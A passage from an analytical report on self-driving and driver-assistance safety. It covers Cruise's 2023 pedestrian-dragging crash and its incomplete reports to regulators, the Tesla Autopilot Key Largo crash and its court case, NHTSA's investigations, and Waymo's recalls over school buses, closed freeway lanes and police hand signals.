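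Koopman says the pull-over "undoubtedly" made her injuries much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the driverless permit, said only that the pull-over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. A Cruise contractor photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, so at least some additional harm seems very likely.

### What Cruise told the public and regulators

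At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman apparently underneath it. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators that day.

Early news reports had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting them. The company showed journalists a video that ended at about the moment of impact. Its staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, even hours after senior communications staff learned that this was misleading. The first public report of the dragging appears to have been a *Forbes* article on 6 October, which quoted a local politician.

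NHTSA wrote to Cruise before a video call on the morning of 3 October, asking how the car had moved after the impact and whether the system or the remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue" in the company's preparatory meeting. The team nevertheless planned to play a full 45-second video and wait for questions. An employee played it over a faulty home internet connection, the part showing the dragging did not come through, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

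Cruise had also prepared to explain, if NHTSA asked, that remote staff had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was a permitted response. This can't have been why the car moved, because it set off before the remote staff had connected.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon and, less than an hour later, filed the written report that federal rules required within a day. The report omitted the dragging, although the instructions required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had written the draft, and Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel approved a version without it. In its ten-day report, Cruise stated that it had no updates. It did not include the dragging until its 30-day report, after General Motors had pressed for a closer review.

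The DMV and Cruise employees still disagree about what the DMV saw at their meeting on 3 October. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency and that Cruise did not disclose the pull-over at the meeting. Cruise employees say they played the full video, again with connection problems. A forensic review could not determine which video they had used. On the same day, Cruise showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials and discussed the dragging with them. This is evidence against a company-wide plan to conceal the dragging, but it does not explain the written reports.

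The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

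In November 2024, Cruise admitted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors hold off on the charge for three years as long as Cruise meets the terms, including paying $500,000, setting up a safety compliance programme and reporting on it every year. No court ruled on intent at a trial, but Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding.

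### Recall, penalties and closure

On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", though in 2026 a person in Dallas died after being thrown into a robotaxi. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

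Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the company's statement that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision, but NHTSA had opened its investigation to assess whether they took enough care around pedestrians. The agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case without saying whether the cars had taken enough care.

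NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports in a September 2024 consent order (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*, 2024). Cruise also paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission (*Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, Transport Topics). With the criminal fine, these penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a May 2024 news report listed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

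Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors later closed the robotaxi service. Cruise had ceased business operations by 14 January 2025, when NHTSA ended its investigation.

Teoh and colleagues write that the crash was enough to shut the programme down. Koopman argues that the way Cruise communicated about the crash did more to stop its operations than the crash did, and Quinn Emanuel called the permit suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise acknowledged that its failure to disclose was one of the DMV's stated grounds for the suspension. But a regulator could reasonably have suspended the permits over the dragging alone, so being open about the crash might not have kept the cars on the road. The service did not close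 for good until more than a year later, so other causes may also have contributed.

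## Deaths in Teslas with a human supposed to supervise

Tesla sells two driver assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Both rely on the driver to supervise, as Uber's safety driver was supposed to in Tempe. But Tesla's customers are ordinary motorists, whereas Uber trained and paid its safety driver for the job.

### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Autopilot on a 2019 Model S combined two features, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and kept a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, and Autosteer kept the car centred in the lane. The driver had to respond to stop signs and traffic lights. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

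Full Self-Driving also follows a route, makes turns, changes lanes and parks. This leaves the driver much less to do, but the system is still driver assistance, so the driver has the same duty to supervise.

Both systems are designed to check that the driver is paying attention. In 2019 the car did this by sensing hands on the steering wheel. Since 2024 the main check has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). According to Tesla's manual, this check does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car.

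### Why better software can make drivers worse

Automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that the NTSB also blamed in Tempe, can cancel out much of the benefit of better software.

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10 miles and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. That is 1,200 mistakes a year, and if the driver misses 1 percent of them, 12 go uncorrected. Now suppose engineers make the system a hundred times more reliable, so that it makes only 12 dangerous mistakes a year. If the driver has grown used to the car driving well and misses half of them, 6 still go uncorrected. Making the system a hundred times more reliable has only halved the number of uncorrected mistakes. These figures are invented, and the real effect depends on how much drivers' attention falls as the system improves.

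NHTSA investigated crashes involving Autopilot and concluded that drivers "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task" and that Tesla's warnings did not keep them attentive. It said Tesla's controls on how people used Autopilot were too weak for a system that did enough of the driving to encourage trust. These findings are good evidence that inattention contributed to the crashes, but weaker evidence that Autopilot caused the inattention, because inattentive drivers are overrepresented in crashes of every kind.

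NHTSA also called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Most drivers understood the system, but 7 percent of two million drivers would be 140,000 people.

### Key Largo, 25 April 2019

George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

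McGee had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. He then pressed the accelerator to go faster. This suspended the speed limit but left the automatic steering on, as Tesla had designed. A dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would no longer brake. The only other alert he got in the next 66 seconds was a visual one, when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car logged no reason for the shutdown.

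The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida treated it as undisputed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car did not sound an alarm or brake.

McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. At 62 mph, or nearly 28 metres a second, the car would take 11 seconds to cover that distance. Assuming the brakes slowed it by 7 metres per second every second, it needed about 55 metres to stop, so by this rough calculation an attentive driver had around nine seconds to react. When Autopilot shut off, the car was only about 46 metres away. A driver who looked up at that alert and took one second to brake would still have hit the Tahoe at about 50 mph.

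In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for ignoring its warnings. Many came less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and drove on with Autopilot working again. On his last trip, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

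### Tesla's defence

Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla, having settled separately with McGee. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury hear their claims that Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn drivers adequately. Stempel (2025) reports that Bloom did not think McGee's admission of unsafe driving automatically made him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

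As the trial began, Tesla said, "This was caused by a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025). In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and that no car then on sale would have stopped while its driver was doing so. McGee had accepted responsibility. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and he later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to respond to a stop sign.

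But McGee also said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The two statements are compatible, because someone can know that a task is their responsibility and still take more risks when they expect the car to catch their mistakes.

Tesla's claim that the car "wasn't driving itself" in the final moments is only partly right. McGee controlled the speed and had a hand on the wheel, but Autosteer stayed on until 1.65 seconds before impact. In a car without automatic steering, a driver who reaches for the floor at 62 mph may soon drift out of the lane, so they have a strong reason to look up.

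### Three features the plaintiffs said were missing

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have braked for the Tahoe, blocked Autopilot from running on that road, and done more to make McGee pay attention.

The plaintiffs' argument about braking was their weakest. Tesla said that in 2019 automatic brakes everywhere were designed to react only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, whereas the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. The car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot operate the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, the same trade-off that led Uber to suppress braking in Tempe. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, acknowledged before the trial that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

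Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had given the public a different impression in September 2016, when he said that the car's radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, even if the cameras could not recognise it. He suggested that this would probably work better with Autopilot on than off.

The plaintiffs had a stronger argument about where Autopilot could operate. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet let drivers switch it on almost anywhere. Tesla argued that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted it to approved roads. It also said a map-based restriction made little sense for a system that steers by lane markings. That second argument is hard to reconcile with the 45 mph limit, because the car could apply the limit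 only if it could detect that it was not on a highway.

It's less clear that blocking Autopilot would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking it would not have stopped McGee from speeding up, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign.

The argument about attention seems the strongest. Tesla replied that only four cars in 2019 used a camera to watch the driver, and that sensors had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. But his eyes were on the floor during that time, so detecting his hands did not show that he was watching the road. Tesla could also have acted on the 23 strikeouts without a camera, by making the lockout last longer than a stop at the roadside. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, said the suspensions Tesla introduced in 2023 would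 "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day, though this is a judgement rather than a test result.

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had already recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect when drivers are not paying attention, but Tesla did not respond.

### Whether the marketing misled him

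Before McGee bought his car, Tesla stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of the video were staged, and one car crashed during filming. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

There is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard Musk's claims, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He said he had probably watched other videos online, including one of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel. Cummings believed that McGee was confused about what Autopilot could do, but admitted that she had no study showing that the name confused users. The marketing is therefore better evidence of what Tesla encouraged drivers in general to believe than of why McGee looked away.

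### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash.

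Tesla won an earlier trial in 2023, but the facts were quite different. Fortune (2023) reports that the company argued that the driver had been drinking and that nothing showed he had switched Autopilot on. A plaintiff who was never in the car is also more sympathetic. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first case of its kind in which the victim was a third party, who had not agreed to anything or read any warnings.

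Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supported Tesla, warning that the judgment would discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features. That could happen if courts punished a company only for offering an imperfect feature. The warning is a weaker objection to the claim about attention, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot and locked out drivers who repeatedly misused it.

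Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal appears to be undecided.

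### The federal investigations

NHTSA has examined Tesla's systems several times since 2021. The table counts only the crashes that the agency linked to each question, and its figures are not crash rates.

| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Crashes | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles | August 2021 | About 765,000 | 11 at the start | Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 |
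| Whether that recall worked | April 2024 | The recalled cars, about 2.03 million | 20 after the recall | No outcome reported |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | 9, one of them fatal; 6 more under review | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Full Self-Driving and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.88 million | 14, with 23 people injured | No upgrade or closure reported |

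Tesla recalled the cars in 2023 because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse, although the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. It sent out an update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update still let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for. NHTSA opened its review four months later, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate for an update shows that the cars received the fix but doesn't show whether it works.

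The investigation into poor visibility is the furthest advanced. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone, so it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust was obscuring the cameras' view. NHTSA is examining whether that software fails to detect the problem or to warn the driver. In several of the crashes, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Just Auto. A driver who gets no warning may not realise that the cameras are obscured, which makes the driver a less reliable backup.

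Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes. NHTSA (2026) is studying how many cars have the updated software and how well it detects poor visibility. In July the agency asked Tesla for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

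The investigation into traffic violations started with 58 reports of cars running red lights, changing into oncoming lanes and breaking other rules. In six of them, a car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2025). NHTSA also said it would look at how the system behaves at railway crossings.

### Two deaths in 2026

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76. Local authorities first said that the driver assistance system was engaged. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary investigation found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which disabled Full Self-Driving. No one touched the brake in the final minutes, and the investigation found that the car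 was going more than 70 mph when it crashed.

This makes Full Self-Driving a less likely cause of the crash in Katy than Autopilot was of the one in Key Largo. Full Self-Driving was off in Katy, while in Key Largo the car kept steering and McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way.

But the finding doesn't explain why the driver accelerated. He told investigators that he had switched on Full Self-Driving while changing the music and then passed out. If so, he did not choose to override the software. Tesla's software treats a pressed accelerator as a command, which is sensible because a driver must be able to overrule the car. But a pedal sensor cannot detect whether the driver is pressing deliberately or is unconscious with his foot resting on the pedal. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in July, and Avila's family is suing him and Tesla.

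The evidence is thinner for a death in Vallejo, California. A Tesla killed a 71-year-old man crossing Interstate 80 on foot at about 2:35 a.m. The driver said Full Self-Driving was on. Police said the car's video showed it travelling at about 70 mph when the man walked from the right shoulder into its path, and that it braked and swerved left before hitting him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*. A second vehicle appears to have hit him as he lay in the road, and its driver did not stop.

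The video can show that the car braked, but not whether Full Self-Driving, the separate emergency braking or the driver applied the brakes. Braking also doesn't prove that the system reacted in good time. At 70 mph a car needs about 70 metres to stop even after the brakes take hold, so an attentive human might well have hit the man too. Judging the system's reaction requires knowing how far away he was when he first became visible, which police have not said.

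Investigators could settle much of this with the car's logs of its pedals, steering and software. Until they do, the public has only the word of the driver or the company, either of which may benefit from shifting the blame. The same problem arose on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla drove into a closed section of the same freeway in Fairfield and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the software was on.

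The Office of Senator Markey warned in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits crash data to Tesla, so that the company's automatic reporting system receives nothing. The worst crashes may therefore be the most likely to be missing from Tesla's figures.

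## Waymo's recalls over school buses, closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Nobody in its cars has to watch the road, so investigators rarely have to work out, as they do with Tesla, whether a person or the software was driving. Waymo also owns every car, records what it does and can update its software remotely, which should make faults easier to find and repair. It still filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. Similar violations continued after two of the recalls, over school buses and freeway construction zones, even though Waymo had updated every car.

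### Faults that every car shares

Waymo's cars share most of their software, so a harmful change can reach thousands of them within weeks. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would make a once-in-a-million-miles mistake about twice a week, while a person driving 12,000 miles a year would make it less than once every 80 years on average. A large fleet therefore exposes rare faults quickly, but it does so on public roads.

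| Recall filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (25E034) | Crashed into chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Finished by 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 (25E084) | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished on 17 November 2025; under federal review |
| May 2026 (26E026) | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final repair still in development at filing |
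| June 2026 (26E035) | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Finished by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 (26E086) | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final repair still in development |
| November 2026 (26E087) | Moved off after a police officer had told a car to stop | 4,488 | Finished on 6 November 2026 |

In half of these cases, Waymo had finished the repair before it filed the recall. It filed the oldest recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), more than four months after the last car got the new software. Waymo had no owners to notify or garage visits to arrange. Verification is the weak point. In its school bus filing, Waymo says it deployed the update after "successful validation", but it does not describe the tests or the criteria for passing them.

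Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Even if that is right, an average over all driving can hide a fault that appears only beside a school bus.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the driver's side and another arm extended at the front to keep children away from the bumper. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing both arms near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely, given how far the fleet drove.

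Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

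Keeping out of a bus's way is usually sensible, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average, but the combination was dangerous. Engineers could have missed the danger if they tested only how accurate the new predictions were, and not how the planner used them beside a bus that was supposed to hold up traffic.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

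The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student "was still in the road", according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so, had a software fix and planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend the service, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

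Waymo relied on a repair that had been in every car for less than three weeks. It could have suspended service near schools for a few hours a day, at modest cost, while it checked the repair.

### The remote agent's "No"

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after Waymo finished the repair, an Austin school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus was in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. These details come from NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

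An empty Waymo car came the other way in the left eastbound lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed on the eastbound side. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

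The human drivers' behaviour makes it hard to argue that the Waymo car was unusually dangerous that morning. The car was right to hesitate, but a trained agent's wrong answer overrode that hesitation. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. The recall dealt with cars that drove on to avoid blocking a bus. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that this happened here, so even fixing the recalled fault perfectly might not have prevented the violation.

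As with the Cruise robotaxi, moving off by mistake can do far more harm than waiting by mistake. One agent's answer could therefore be enough to keep a car stopped, while letting it go could require more evidence. If each agent wrongly answers "no" once in 100 such cases, requiring two agents to agree would cut that to once in 10,000, but only if their errors were independent. Two people looking at the same unclear picture would often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

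Extra checks also need extra staff, and Waymo had too few a month earlier, in December 2025, when a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put traffic lights out. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS. That day the staff received more requests than they could handle. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which draws on an investigation by Fast Company. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

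When requests arrive even slightly faster than agents can handle them, a long queue soon forms. If 100 agents each handle one request a minute and 120 requests arrive every minute, 1,200 cars are waiting after an hour. Requests are spread out on an ordinary day, but a blackout makes many cars send the same request at once.

### Whether the school bus repair worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the recall had fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 cars. NHTSA had found "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. The agency will also assess what caused the later incidents.

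The finding shows that violations continued after the repair, but the repair may still have reduced them. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period afterwards could be several times as long. If it was, the great majority of incidents would have come after the repair even if cars had kept passing buses at the same rate. "Most" could also mean 55 percent or 95 percent, and there is no public total to show which. Some later incidents may have had a different cause, as the one on East Oltorf Street apparently did.

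Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is some evidence of progress, since the company had received 12 in seven weeks the previous autumn. But Waymo receives a citation only if someone records the violation and an authority acts on it. Austin's bus had cameras that film passing cars, which other districts may lack. Waymo stated in its own filing that the first known event caused by the fault did not lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

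The autumn citations give a rough estimate of how long it takes to verify a repair like this on the road. There were 12 in 50 days, or about one every four days. If the update had done nothing, about 12 days without a citation would occur by chance only around 5 percent of the time, so two weeks without one would be good evidence that the update had helped. Showing that it had cut the rate by more than 90 percent would take ten times as long, or about four months of school days without a citation. These estimates assume that citations are independent and the amount of driving is constant. Waymo declared the repair sufficient within three weeks, too soon for road experience alone to support that claim.

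### Closed lanes on freeways

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and filed a recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

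Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, described construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He said the car sped up and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

The filing gives two causes, which could occur together: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these could interact, though Waymo's planner may work differently. Suppose a planner gives every possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. Staying behind traffic that is braking sharply carries a penalty of 40, and entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 100. If the software estimates only a 30 percent chance that the cones mark a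 closure, the expected penalty for driving between them is 30, so the car enters the lane. Engineers can improve the recognition or raise the penalty for entering, but with a very high penalty, a single stray cone could make the car brake hard in fast traffic.

Waymo said it had improved recognition, given construction zones more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the update.

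Between 1 October and 6 November, cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, they failed to identify closures marked by cones, patrol cars or works vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone. None of the 11 events caused a collision or injury.

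California police also reported that a Waymo car tried to pass patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, Rivers reports. This kind of closure moves with the police, so a map prepared in advance cannot show it, and software that recognises cones may still fail to recognise it.

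On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May. The order stands until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

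The DMV had good grounds for the order. Nobody had been hurt, but road crews work on foot in these zones, and a car at freeway speed would probably kill anyone it hit. Waymo had also had two chances to fix the problem. It filed recall 26E086 on 19 November and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month.

Keeping cars off freeways narrows their operational design domain. This is the easiest fix to check, because anyone who sees a driverless Waymo on a freeway knows the restriction has failed. Limits that apply only at certain times and places are less dependable. Waymo's filing on flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a car on a road with a 40 mph limit that detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. That day, 20 April, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May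 it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. Such limits work only if the company can predict where flooding or roadworks will occur.

### An officer the car could no longer see

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car. Once they had cleared, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle that had been out of view. Waymo found that its software had not retained the officer's instruction while the officer was hidden. Waymo knew of no other collision with this cause and finished updating its cars on 6 November.

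A federal crash report from Austin that month probably describes the same collision, though nothing published confirms the match. According to the report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a Waymo car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic and drove on "after cross traffic cleared". A car that an officer had directed into the junction then hit it. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, both cars had to be towed, and the report lists no injuries. The report does not mention an officer telling the Waymo car to stop, so if this is the same crash, Waymo left the fact that best explains it out of its first account.

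A traffic light shows its instruction continuously, so a car can usually check it again just before moving. A police officer may give a hand signal for two seconds and then turn to other drivers, but the instruction still applies.

A self-driving car's planner has to store a police officer's instruction and keep obeying it until something cancels it. If an officer tells the car to stop at a junction and a few seconds later is hidden behind a lorry, the car should wait. But its sensors may now show the same clear junction they would show if there had never been an officer, in which case the car should go. A planner that uses only the current view must do the same thing in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Better cameras cannot fix this, because the missing information is in the past.

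Deciding what cancels an officer's signal to stop is the hard part. A wave from the same officer clearly should. A fixed time limit would be risky because the car would eventually set off in front of an officer who was still hidden. With no limit, the car might wait long after the police had left. A cautious design might keep the car still and ask remote assistance, although the answer remote assistance gave on East Oltorf Street shows that this can fail too.

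Uber's software had a related weakness in Tempe. Like Waymo's, it had already collected the information it needed, but it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

Other companies' driverless cars also cause problems for police. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers of a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026).

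### The child in Santa Monica

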